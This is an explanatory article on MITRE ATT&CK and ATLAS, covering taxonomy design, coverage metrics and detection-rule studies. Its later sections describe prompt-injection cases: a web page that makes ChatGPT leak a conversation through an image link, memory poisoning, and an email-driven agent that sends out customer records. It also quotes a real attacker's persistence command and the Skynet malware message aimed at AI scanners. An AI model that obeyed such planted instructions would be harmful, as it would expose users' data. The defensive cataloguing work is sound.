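# MITRE ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS as shared vocabularies and coverage checklists for security and machine-learning teams

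## What ATT&CK and ATLAS contain, and what teams use them for

MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer systems and move around inside them. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it and lets anyone use it for free. Security teams use its names and numbers to write up incidents, label the rules that raise alarms on their networks and compare products before buying them. ATLAS, also from MITRE, has the same layout but covers attacks on AI systems. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them.

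The design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) traces ATT&CK to FMX, an internal research project on a closely monitored part of MITRE's corporate network. One team imitated known attackers, another tried to catch them, and both needed the same list of what real attackers did. The first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques. The FMX researchers judged their success by how well they detected documented attacker behaviour, so the list has been used to score defences from the start.

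The catalogue has since grown to cover Linux, macOS, cloud services, mobile phones and industrial control systems. According to the October page of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version, v20, started on 13 October 2026. It includes some new AI-related techniques. The largest part, Enterprise, covers corporate networks and the cloud, and contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. All counts below refer to Enterprise.

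### From an aim to a logged command

In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's immediate goal in taking an action. Suppose an attacker has persuaded an employee to open a malicious attachment and now has a program running on her Windows computer. The program stops when she restarts the machine, but the attacker wants to keep access. ATT&CK calls this tactic Persistence. Each tactic heads one column of the table that MITRE calls the matrix.

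One way to persist is to have the operating system restart the program on a schedule. In ATT&CK, this is the technique Scheduled Task/Job (T1053). A technique is a general way of achieving a tactic. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) lists Windows, Linux, macOS, containers and network devices among the platforms it applies to. Using the Windows Task Scheduler is a sub-technique, T1053.005.

A procedure is what one particular attacker or tool did. The entry for T1053.005, MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), lists well over a hundred of them. One comes from a program that the hacking group APT3 used to download further malware:

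`schtasks /create /tn "mysc" /tr C:\Users\Public\test.exe /sc ONLOGON /ru "System"`

`schtasks` is the Windows utility for managing scheduled tasks. The rest of the line creates a task named "mysc" that runs test.exe whenever someone logs on, under the System account, which has far more privileges than an ordinary user. If administrators have turned on the right auditing, Windows records the full command when it runs and the creation of the new task. A detection rule is a query that raises an alert when records like these match it. A simple rule might match commands that contain `schtasks`, `/create` and "System".

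Other procedures under the same identifier leave different traces. According to MITRE, the group Kimsuky registered a task through PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, under a name that imitated a Chrome update. The malware Ramsay can schedule tasks through a Windows programming interface. The malware Tarrask creates hidden tasks that an administrator may not see when listing the machine's scheduled tasks. In the SolarWinds compromise, the group APT29 edited a legitimate task to run their tools, then restored its original settings.

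The aim can differ too. During the 2022 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, the Sandworm Team used scheduled tasks to launch CaddyWiper, a program that destroys data, at a chosen time. They needed to run their code but did not need to keep their access. For this reason, ATT&CK treats tactics as tags, so a technique can have several and appear in several columns. The columns do not form a sequence. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that an attacker's goals change during an operation and that a single intrusion may not involve every tactic.

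One procedure can also fall under several labels. Strom and colleagues describe an attacker who uses PowerShell to inject code into LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, and then copies passwords from its memory. This procedure has three labels: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory.

An entry also contains advice for defenders. For T1053.005, MITRE lists four mitigations (controls), including letting only administrators create scheduled tasks on remote machines and making tasks run under their creator's account instead of System. The advice on detection changed most in v18, released in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported that the release's biggest changes were in the defensive content, and the security company Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* described the new guidance as more structured and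 more focused on behaviour. In the 2020 design, each technique had a free-text passage on how defenders might detect it. The entry for scheduled tasks now points to a numbered detection strategy, DET0441, and under it an analytic, AN1221, which describes a chain of events in which somebody creates, changes or deletes a task by any of several routes, and then one of the Windows processes that run scheduled tasks starts a program. The v20 catalogue has 703 such strategies and 1,770 analytics. Analytics of this kind are descriptions, which a team has to turn into working queries for its own logs.

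### What earns an entry

ATT&CK catalogues observed attacker behaviour. MITRE's *Contribute* page, which explains how outsiders can propose additions, excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises, where people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Proposers must supply references or other evidence that real attackers used the behaviour, and explain how it differs from what the catalogue already holds. For information about attacker groups, Strom and colleagues describe checking whether the source is consistent, whether it has been reliable before and whether others corroborate it. MITRE does not accept leaked or classified material.

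The rule has not always been this strict, and MITRE's pages are not entirely consistent about it. The 2020 design paper allowed MITRE, at its discretion, to include techniques from published red-team research that attackers were not known to have used. MITRE's FAQ page, which is less explicit than the *Contribute* page, still mentions research on new techniques as a source, on the grounds that attackers often adopt new methods quickly.

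A technique enters ATT&CK only after an attacker has used it, a defender has noticed, and someone has published a report. MITRE then adds it in one of its two main releases a year. Strom and colleagues write that the vast majority of incidents that defenders discover never become public. They also note that there are fewer reports about Linux and Mac systems than about Windows, so a short list of techniques for a platform may reflect a shortage of reports. ATT&CK is incomplete by design, because its makers gave up breadth to keep out attacks that nobody is likely to carry out.

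How much one entry covers is also a matter of editorial judgement, and Strom and colleagues discuss two examples. Process Injection, which means running malicious code inside a legitimate program, became a technique with its own sub-techniques because the variations share a core but differ in how they work. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a badly built web form, falls under Exploit Public-Facing Application instead of having its own entry, because for ATT&CK's purposes it is one more way of exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. As a result, two cells of the matrix can cover very different amounts of attacker behaviour.

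ATLAS, which grew out of a 2020 project by MITRE, Microsoft and others, accepts demonstrations by researchers and red teams as well as real incidents. An ATLAS technique may therefore have worked against an AI system only in a laboratory, whereas ATT&CK's *Contribute* rule requires that a real attacker has used the technique. The identifiers look much alike, so readers who use both catalogues need to remember this difference.

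### Coverage as a fraction

A team that has labelled its detection rules with technique identifiers can calculate its technique coverage. This is the share of techniques in the catalogue that have at least one labelled rule or another stated defence. A team with rules for 150 of the 222 techniques in v19 has 68% coverage.

Teams usually show the result as a heat map, which they can make with MITRE's free ATT&CK Navigator. The map displays the matrix as fifteen columns of boxes, one column for each tactic. In the Persistence column, for example, a team might color the box for Scheduled Task/Job green because it has a rule labeled T1053.005, and leave Pre-OS Boot, a technique for hiding in software that runs before the operating system starts, white because it has no rule for it. Some teams use darker shades for more rules. Much of the map's appeal is that a manager can read it in a few seconds.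 However, the green box for Scheduled Task/Job may rest on a single Windows rule, although the technique also covers Linux, macOS and containers.

In a MITRE paper, Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK "is not intended to provide a checklist" and that covering every technique is unrealistic. Their example is `ipconfig`, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to find out where they are on a network, but technicians also run it routinely. Alerting on every use would overwhelm analysts, so recording its use may be enough coverage. But recording only `ipconfig` can be too little, because a PowerShell command returns the same details. Strom and colleagues ask anyone who claims coverage to be able to explain which procedures they cover.

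MITRE's *Get Started* page gives the same advice more bluntly: "Don't shout 'Bingo' when you have one technique." Finding one way attackers carry out a technique does not justify colouring its box green. The page also tells readers not to aim for 100% or limit themselves to the matrix. It still recommends the Navigator for visualising defensive coverage, among other uses, so MITRE objects only to treating the map as finished.

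Another problem with the fraction is that both its numerator and its denominator depend on how MITRE arranges the catalogue. The sizes of some past versions give an idea of how much the catalogue has changed. The earlier figures come from Strom and colleagues and from the July 2020 release notes, in which MITRE (2020) introduced sub-techniques in full. The v19 figures come from the April page of MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

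| Version of ATT&CK for Enterprise | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| First public release, May 2015 | 96 | none |
| Before the change of July 2020 | 266 | none |
| v7, July 2020 | 156 | 272 |
| v19, April 2026 | 222 | 475 |
| v20, October 2026 | 227 | 479 |

If the team with 150 covered techniques changed nothing, its coverage dropped from 68% to 66% when v20 replaced v19. The change in 2020 could be much larger. For example, a team with rules for 133 of the 266 old techniques had 50% coverage. If those rules fell under 100 of the 156 new techniques, its coverage rose to 64% without any new rules.

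In v19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE replaced the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth covers techniques for blending in with normal activity, so that security tools keep running but miss the attacker. Defense Impairment covers interference with the tools themselves, such as switching them off or deleting logs. Some techniques belong to both.

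Suppose the old column had ten techniques and a team had rules for six of them, or 60% coverage. After the split, seven of the ten are under Stealth and four are under Defense Impairment, with one in both. If the team's rules cover five of the seven and two of the four, counting the shared one twice, the heat map now shows 71% for Stealth and 50% for Defense Impairment. The team's rules are the same, but it now seems to have a weak spot that was not visible in April, which may be useful to see.

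Labels can also go out of date. MITRE merged the old technique Impair Defenses, T1562, into a new one, T1685, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* describes. If one of the team's two rules for Defense Impairment still has the old label, software that recognises only v19 will not count it, and the coverage figure will fall from 50% to 25%. The rule will still raise the same alerts, and D3 Security points out that attackers did not change their behaviour on 28 April. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, from the security-monitoring vendor Elastic, tells customers how to find and relabel the affected custom rules so that their coverage "stays accurate". A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without a version number, and a difference between figures from different versions does not establish a trend.

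### Four uses

MITRE names four common uses of ATT&CK: building detections, organising intelligence about attackers, imitating attackers in exercises, and assessing an organisation's defences. To judge how far one can rely on the catalogues, it is more useful to sort the uses by what the catalogue has to get right for each.

When analysts use ATT&CK to describe a past attack, two people reading the same incident report should choose the same identifiers. Otherwise, counts across many reports mean little. Strom and colleagues tell analysts to use a sub-technique when the evidence is specific enough and the broader technique otherwise, without assuming details that the report leaves out. They also advise against identifying the attacker from techniques alone, since many groups use the same ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used ATT&CK to label the activity of 832 accounts it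 had banned, and found all 14 of the tactics that ATT&CK had before v19.

Checking detection coverage also requires the procedures within a technique to be equivalent. When a team colours Scheduled Task/Job green because it has a rule for the `schtasks` command, it treats that rule as covering the rest of the technique, including tasks that malware creates through a programming interface. This is safer when the procedures look more alike in the logs.

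A team choosing safeguards needs to know how well each one works. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with companies, links attack techniques to standard lists of safeguards. Its *T1053.005 Scheduled Task Mappings*, made for an older version of ATT&CK, includes account management, separation of duties and least privilege (giving each account only the rights it needs) among the safeguards against malicious scheduled tasks. The mapping marks each of them "Protects". A team that can afford only one of the three also needs to know how many attacks each would stop, and at what cost.

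Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a particular system before it does. A company about to release an email assistant built on a language model has no incidents of its own to study, but its engineers can go through ATT&CK and ATLAS entry by entry and ask whether each attack would work against their design. They need the catalogues to be nearly complete, because they will miss any unlisted attack unless someone thinks of it. ATLAS's looser entry rule helps here, since it includes attacks that have been demonstrated in a laboratory but not yet used against a real victim.

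## A shared vocabulary for security and machine-learning teams: the making of ATLAS

ATLAS began as an attempt to get security analysts and machine-learning researchers to describe the same attacks in the same words. Analysts already had ATT&CK, and researchers had a large academic literature on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can fool, corrupt or copy a trained model. Hyrum Anderson, who worked on machine-learning security at Microsoft, described the gap between the two groups at a conference in February 2021. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021), he said that researchers had written more than 2,000 papers in a few years about examples such as two near-identical pictures of a tabby cat that a model classifies differently. Security staff were busy with phishing, ransomware and leaked cloud passwords, and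 could not see how such examples related to their work.

### What firms said in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reported interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their models. All eight authors worked at Microsoft. At each organisation they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person held both roles.

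Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst called it futuristic compared with the malware and targeted phishing the organisation already faced. Many analysts assumed that somebody had already hardened the popular toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow. When asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this choice partly reflected the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages.

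The most quoted figure from these interviews is reported inconsistently. Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. Their findings section gives 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), the documentation for the matrix that followed, gives the figure as 25 organisations that "did not know how" to secure their systems, which describes a lack of knowledge rather than tools. Both shares are close to nine in ten. But 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care, none was a startup, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. The interviews record what fairly cautious organisations lacked in 2020 and can't be used to judge how prepared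 firms are now.

Kumar and colleagues proposed a public collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK. Researchers would register each new attack they published, and security analysts could look up these attacks alongside attacks on conventional systems.

### From threat matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft, MITRE and their partners published a first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The partners included IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and researchers from Toronto, Cardiff and Carnegie Mellon universities. Microsoft's contributors included Blake Strom, first author of ATT&CK's design paper.

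Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explained why the matrix looked like ATT&CK. Microsoft regarded protecting machine learning as a job for security staff and did not want them to have to learn a new framework. Many already knew ATT&CK. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey in which more than 80% of companies used it in their security response. Microsoft also said that attackers combined adversarial machine learning with ordinary methods such as phishing, and that they stole models mainly as a step towards fooling them.

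Some of the early cases involved no machine-learning technique. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* describes how a researcher got into the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, because a configuration error let anyone register an account. The repository contained production passwords, keys to cloud storage and 70,000 video samples. Testing the company's model on altered photographs would not have revealed the configuration error.

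By October 2021 the matrix had become ATLAS. It had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2021). The two new tactics are now called AI Model Access, which covers gaining some way to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the target model or crafting inputs to fool it.

### Microsoft's attack on its own cloud service

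One of the early cases is a red-team exercise against an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. ATLAS's record is brief, but Anderson described what appears to be the same exercise in more detail. In his account, people requested computing resources through a web portal, and a machine-learning model decided which physical computer each job would run on. If the red team could get the model to crowd too many demanding jobs onto one computer, the other jobs there would slow down or stop.

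MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July 2026, breaks the operation into eight steps. The record gives only the steps and the ATLAS techniques. The table adds the usual machine-learning terms for each step and assigns owners based on a common division of work, which a particular company might well change.

| Step | Machine-learning term | ATLAS technique | Likely owner of the fix |
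|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather information about the model | Attacker's prior knowledge | Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) | Machine-learning team: what it publishes |
| 2. Enter the network with a valid account | None; papers usually take access as given | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Security team: logins |
| 3. Find the model file and training data | Access to the model's parameters and data | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Machine-learning team: storage permissions |
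| 4. Copy them out | Model theft | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Security team: monitoring of outgoing data |
| 5. Search offline for inputs the model handles badly | White-box generation of adversarial examples | White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000) | Machine-learning team: run the same search first |
| 6. Reach the live model through an exposed interface | Query access | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Security team: who may call the interface |
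| 7. Try the inputs on the live model | Testing whether the examples transfer | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Both: logging and review of odd requests |
| 8. Submit them in earnest and disrupt the service | Evasion attack | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Machine-learning team and service owner: limits on allocation |

A security team can learn from the machine-learning column why anyone would copy a scheduling model's training data, which may be worth little in itself. Attackers who have the data and the model can try as many requests as they like on their own computers, outside the company's monitoring. Anderson said his team worked offline partly because they did not know what logging surrounded the live model. By step 8 there may be little to notice, since the requests come from a valid account through the normal interface. An alert at step 3 or 4 would still leave the security team time to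 act.

The machine-learning team can learn from this case too, because a working login and loose permissions were enough for a white-box attack, in which the attacker can inspect the model. Researchers often study such attacks, but an engineer may think them unrealistic for a model that never leaves the company. Anderson warned that internal models "are not safe by default" and recommended a sanity check on the model's decisions, such as one that stops it from allocating more of a computer's capacity than exists. Such a check works even if nobody recognises the malicious request.

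The accounts disagree about step 3, however. In ATLAS's record, the team found the model file. In Anderson's account, they found readable training data and key parts of the data-collection process, and used these to build a rough copy of the model. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a glossary entry from the training company CyberDefenders, says the team rebuilt the model by sending it queries. MITRE credits Anderson's group with reporting the case, so his version deserves more weight than the glossary's.

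The right label for step 5 depends on which version is true. White-Box Optimization fits only if the team had the real model. If they worked from a copy, the right labels are Create Proxy AI Model and Black-Box Transfer, which means designing inputs on a copy and hoping they also work on the original. The most urgent fix also depends on the version, and could be locking away the model file, restricting who can read the training data, or limiting how many queries one account may send. An analyst could use ATLAS terms correctly to describe any of the three versions and still have the engineers start with the wrong fix.

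### Four words with two meanings

In a machine-learning paper, an attack is usually a procedure for producing inputs or training data that make a model fail. In the Azure case, that procedure is step 5. Security analysts use the word for the whole operation, and so does ATLAS. If an engineer reports that the model withstood an attack, the security team should ask which steps the engineer tried.

"Evasion" is more easily misunderstood. Until v19, ATT&CK had a tactic called Defense Evasion, where the word meant avoiding detection. *AI 100-2*, the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2025, defines an evasion attack as changing an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong answer, even if nobody is trying to detect the attacker.

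ATLAS uses "evasion" in both senses. Its Defense Evasion tactic means getting past AI-based security software, while its Evade AI Model technique can mean fooling any model. MITRE files the technique under different tactics in different cases. When researchers got malware past a detector made by the security company Kaspersky, the tactic was Defense Evasion. The tactic was Initial Access when a man used stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs to pass the identity company ID.me's checks and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In the Azure case, the tactic is Impact because the team only wanted the model to make a bad decision and was not hiding from it.

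To a machine-learning engineer, robustness usually means that small or unusual changes to an input do not much alter the model's answer. An operations engineer may use the word to mean that a service keeps running when something goes wrong. The allocation model could pass a machine-learning robustness test while the service still failed, if nothing stopped a computer from accepting more work than it could do. ATLAS does not help clarify the word, because it lists what attackers do and robustness is a property of the system.

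A "threat model" in a research paper is often a paragraph of assumptions about the attacker, such as "white-box access, no control over training data". Security teams use the term for the result of analysing how a whole system could be attacked. They would want to know how an attacker gets white-box access, which steps 2 to 4 of the Azure case describe.

### NIST, OWASP and the cost of several lists

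NIST's taxonomy is the closest to the threat models in research papers. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and treats predictive and generative AI separately. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its ranking of web application flaws, publishes one top-ten list for applications built on language models and another for AI agents. Many entries are product weaknesses that a developer can look for in the code, such as Improper Output Handling. A guide from BUBT, a Bangladeshi university, recommends the language-model list for code review and ATLAS for planning red-team exercises and writing detection rules.

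A case from MITRE's data file shows how differently they treat one attack. A researcher put instructions in a web page. When a user had ChatGPT fetch the page through a plugin, ChatGPT followed the instructions and added an image to its reply. The image's address pointed to the researcher's server and contained the user's conversation, so loading the image sent the conversation to the researcher.

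MITRE divides this into seven steps, from writing the prompt to harming the user. In NIST's terms, it is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. A developer using OWASP's 2025 list would probably file it under Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure, and perhaps Improper Output Handling, because the application loaded an image from an address the model had written. The OWASP label points a developer to the code that displays images. ATLAS's steps are more useful to an analyst, who can look for a request to an unfamiliar server just after a plugin fetches a page.

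A company can use all of these lists, but it has to translate between them. If its developers log flaws by OWASP category, its researchers write in NIST's terms and its analysts tag alerts with ATLAS identifiers, somebody has to maintain a table that links the three, and many entries will not match one to one. Counts from different lists cannot be compared either. The leaked conversation is one incident, but it counts as seven steps in ATLAS and two or three categories in OWASP.

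Some information is lost in classification. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Azure exercise under Software Vulnerability, Information Leak and Adversarial Example. These headings are reasonable for a search, but none covers the valid account the team used to get into the network.

The links also go out of date, even between MITRE's own catalogues. ATLAS's July 2026 file still listed Defense Evasion as a tactic, although MITRE had split it in ATT&CK in April. With v20, MITRE has also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, so a team labelling an attack on an AI system may have to look in both catalogues.

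### Agents, and how much evidence an entry has

Many of ATLAS's recent additions cover AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a code interpreter. In a release dated September 2025, MITRE and the agent-security company Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents. Zenity counts 14 agent-focused entries from this first round.

One ATLAS technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning, is planting text in the material that an agent carries forward from earlier work. It has separate sub-techniques for a single conversation thread and for the agent's long-term memory. In one ATLAS example of the memory version, a researcher hid instructions in a shared Google document. When a user referred to the document, ChatGPT stored false facts in its memory, and they were still there in later conversations.

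Another new entry is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out with its own tools. Zenity's researchers built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built, and sent it emails containing instructions. The agent retrieved private customer records and emailed them out. A security team that watches for unfamiliar programs could easily miss this, because the agent normally sends email. Microsoft fixed the issue and the original prompts no longer work, though MITRE notes that others might.

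Zenity sells protection against the kinds of attack it helps to define. It has since contributed more techniques to ATLAS, which it describes to security leaders as "a practical blueprint for defense" (Zenity, 2026). Its commercial interest is a good reason to mark the strength of the evidence on each entry, but does not make the entries wrong, since anyone can read the demonstrations behind them.

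The September 2025 release of ATLAS introduced a technique-maturity field with three values. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means that a real attacker has used it in an incident. A team that wants something closer to ATT&CK's standard of evidence can look only at the Realized entries.

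Even those need careful reading, because a technique can be rated Realized if attackers have used it, whether or not it worked. One ATLAS incident concerns Skynet, a malware sample with a message telling AI-based scanners to report "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The researchers who found the malware tried the message on several models, and it did not work. A broad technique's rating may also be a poor guide to its narrower versions. MITRE rates Acquire Public AI Artifacts as Realized, but its sub-technique for acquiring datasets only as Demonstrated.

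*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes how ATLAS then grew under Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed to the phase that ended in spring 2026. That phase helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and a filter that sorts the matrix by maturity. The project also produced instructions that teams could use to imitate attacks on their own systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

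MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so it can add new attacks there sooner than in ATT&CK, though teams will have to check their labels more often. MITRE has also started to publish quick analyses of AI security incidents. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could cut off several attack paths at once.

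### Does a shared vocabulary help?

People who work with ATLAS tend to think a shared vocabulary helps teams secure AI systems. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without one, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Cunningham and Dotter write that shared language helped to transform traditional cybersecurity and that AI security needs the same. These are informed opinions, but neither source gives a measurement. Thoughtworks does not say how many projects it is describing, and Cunningham and Dotter write for the organisation that maintains ATLAS.

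Interviews with practitioners offer better evidence about the problem than about the remedy. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) summarises one study in which 22 organisations considered 24 of 33 offensive uses of AI a significant threat, and another in which 15 interviews found signs of rudimentary attacks on AI in the wild. It also acknowledges that many of the settings academics study are rather artificial, a criticism similar to Anderson's complaint about the cat. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants that attributed practitioners' low awareness to their putting functionality ahead of security. Its own interviews were designed partly to test whether people's concern about attacks depends on their background in security, machine learning or privacy.

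Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers in 2023 about why their companies did not defend their models. The obstacles were a lack of motivation and teaching within the organisation, difficulty in assessing the risk, and goals that favoured other work. ATLAS could help with the teaching, and its case studies might make the risk easier to judge, but it can do little when a company puts other goals first, such as releasing a product on time.

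None of these studies compared teams that used ATLAS with teams that did not. A fair test would pair analysts with machine-learning engineers, give every pair the same incident, let half the pairs use ATLAS, and compare how soon they agreed on the cause and whether their fix worked. The benefit is plausible but unmeasured, and two people using the same catalogue can still label the same event differently.

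### Failures without an attacker

MITRE defines all 16 ATLAS tactics by what "the adversary" is doing. Kumar and colleagues likewise limited their interviews to what adversaries do. They left out reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training, and distributional shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data.

Distributional shift could have broken the Azure service without a red team. Suppose customers begin to run a new kind of software that needs far more memory than anything in the training data. The model's predictions for it are wrong, so several copies are placed on one computer, and everybody's work there stops. The damage is the same as in the exercise, but nobody has misused an account and no ATLAS technique applies. Anderson's sanity check on allocations would help in both cases.

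ATLAS covers a model's mistakes when an attacker can exploit them. In one case, researchers asked ChatGPT how to upload a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and it told them to install a software package that did not exist. They registered an empty package under that name and counted more than 30,000 downloads. ATLAS includes the case because an attacker could have put malicious code in the package. It would not include a case where a customer loses money by following a chatbot's wrong advice, because no adversary is involved.

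OWASP's language-model list is broader than ATLAS because it includes failures that involve no attacker. It has an entry for Misinformation, and its entry for Excessive Agency covers harmful actions by an application with too much power, whether somebody manipulated the model or the model made a mistake. A company that requires an ATLAS technique on every AI incident report will push its staff to invent attackers for accidents or leave the accidents out. It needs a separate category for accidents and somebody assigned to review them.

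## Detection rules: what a coverage percentage counts

A coverage percentage counts labels, so it is useful only if the labelled rules work well and other people would have chosen the same labels. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign examined rules from products that run on millions of machines. They believe theirs was the first independent study of the subject.

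The researchers studied endpoint detection, which means watching laptops and servers for signs of an attack. They copied four rulesets in October 2022 and compared them with ATT&CK v11, which had 191 techniques. Three rulesets came from the commercial products Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. The fourth was Sigma, a public collection of rules from hundreds of contributors, written in a format not tied to any one product. The researchers left out rules without an ATT&CK label, and ignored sub-techniques because vendors did not commonly label rules at that level. Their figures are therefore four years old and describe the rules that vendors offered, which may differ from those any customer had switched on.

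### Green boxes that rest on weak rules

| Ruleset | Labelled rules | Techniques with a rule | Share of 191 | Share counting only high-scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (by urgency) |

Elastic had about half as many rules as Splunk but covered nearly as many techniques. Vendors write many rules for a few techniques and very few for most others. Carbon Black had 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, in which an attacker runs malicious code through a trusted program already on the computer. In each commercial product, between 19 and 25 techniques had only one rule.

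Some heat maps, such as TeskaLabs's (2026), use darker shades for techniques with more rules, so ten rules that all look for the same command darken the box without detecting other ways to use the technique. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) similarly lists how many rules Sigma, Elastic, Splunk and MITRE's own collection have for each technique, with a note that one rule may count towards several techniques.

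The last column of the table uses the risk scores that vendors gave their own rules. A risk score combines how likely an alert is to mean a real attack with how much damage that attack could do. One Splunk rule raises an alert whenever somebody uses `curl` or `wget`, two common tools for downloading files. Attackers use them to bring more tools into a network, so the rule is labeled Ingress Tool Transfer, but administrators also use them all the time. Splunk gave the rule a risk score of 1 out of 100, but it counts as much in a coverage percentage as a rule with a score of 90.

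When Virkud and colleagues removed the rules with low and medium risk scores, coverage fell by about half for both Splunk and Elastic. The size of this drop depends on the cut-off, which they borrowed from a standard scale for rating software flaws. When they kept the medium-risk rules, coverage was 43% for Splunk and 42% for Elastic. When they scored Splunk's rules only by how likely an alert was to be real, the high-scoring rules covered 46%. A low-risk alert can also be useful when several others come from the same computer. The figures of 25% and 26% are best read as the coverage that remains if analysts have time only for the most serious alerts.

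The vendors mostly favoured the same techniques. Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by their share of each product's rules and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The three pairs of products scored between 0.63 and 0.74.

The three products differed more in the parts of the matrix with few rules. ATT&CK v11 had 13 techniques under Impact, the tactic for damaging or disrupting a victim's systems. Twelve of the techniques had a rule in at least one product, but only one had a rule in all three. A consultant could use this comparison to persuade a company with one of these products to buy a second. The company's coverage would rise, but the consultant would still need to check whether the new rules detect anything the old ones miss.

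### Why 53 techniques had no commercial rule

The three commercial products all lacked rules for the same 53 of the 191 techniques. To find out why, three of the researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each technique, then agreed on likely reasons. Some techniques had more than one.

| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested detection works poorly | 21 | Execution Guardrails: malware runs only if it finds itself on the intended victim's system |
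| The target is not a laptop or server that the product watches | 13 | Compromise Infrastructure: taking over cloud servers, for instance |
| The rule depends on which applications the customer uses | 9 | Steal Application Access Token |
| MITRE's advice is too vague | 9 | Data from Configuration Repository |
| The attacker acts on somebody else's site | 8 | Gather Victim Org Information: reading a company's social media, for instance |
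| The rule would have to follow a chain of events | 4 | Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure |
| The activity is in hardware or firmware | 3 | Hardware Additions |
| The activity involves removable media, such as USB sticks | 3 | Data from Removable Media |
| The activity depends on human behaviour | 1 | Phishing for Information |
| Unknown | 2 | Browser Information Discovery |

For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, MITRE warned that its own suggestion had problems. The researchers judged the other seven. One was Search Victim-Owned Websites, in which attackers read a company's website to prepare for an attack. The company could look for suspicious visits, but an attacker reading the staff page looks much like a job applicant. A vendor that wanted 100% coverage would still have to write a rule, and its customers would have to deal with the false alarms.

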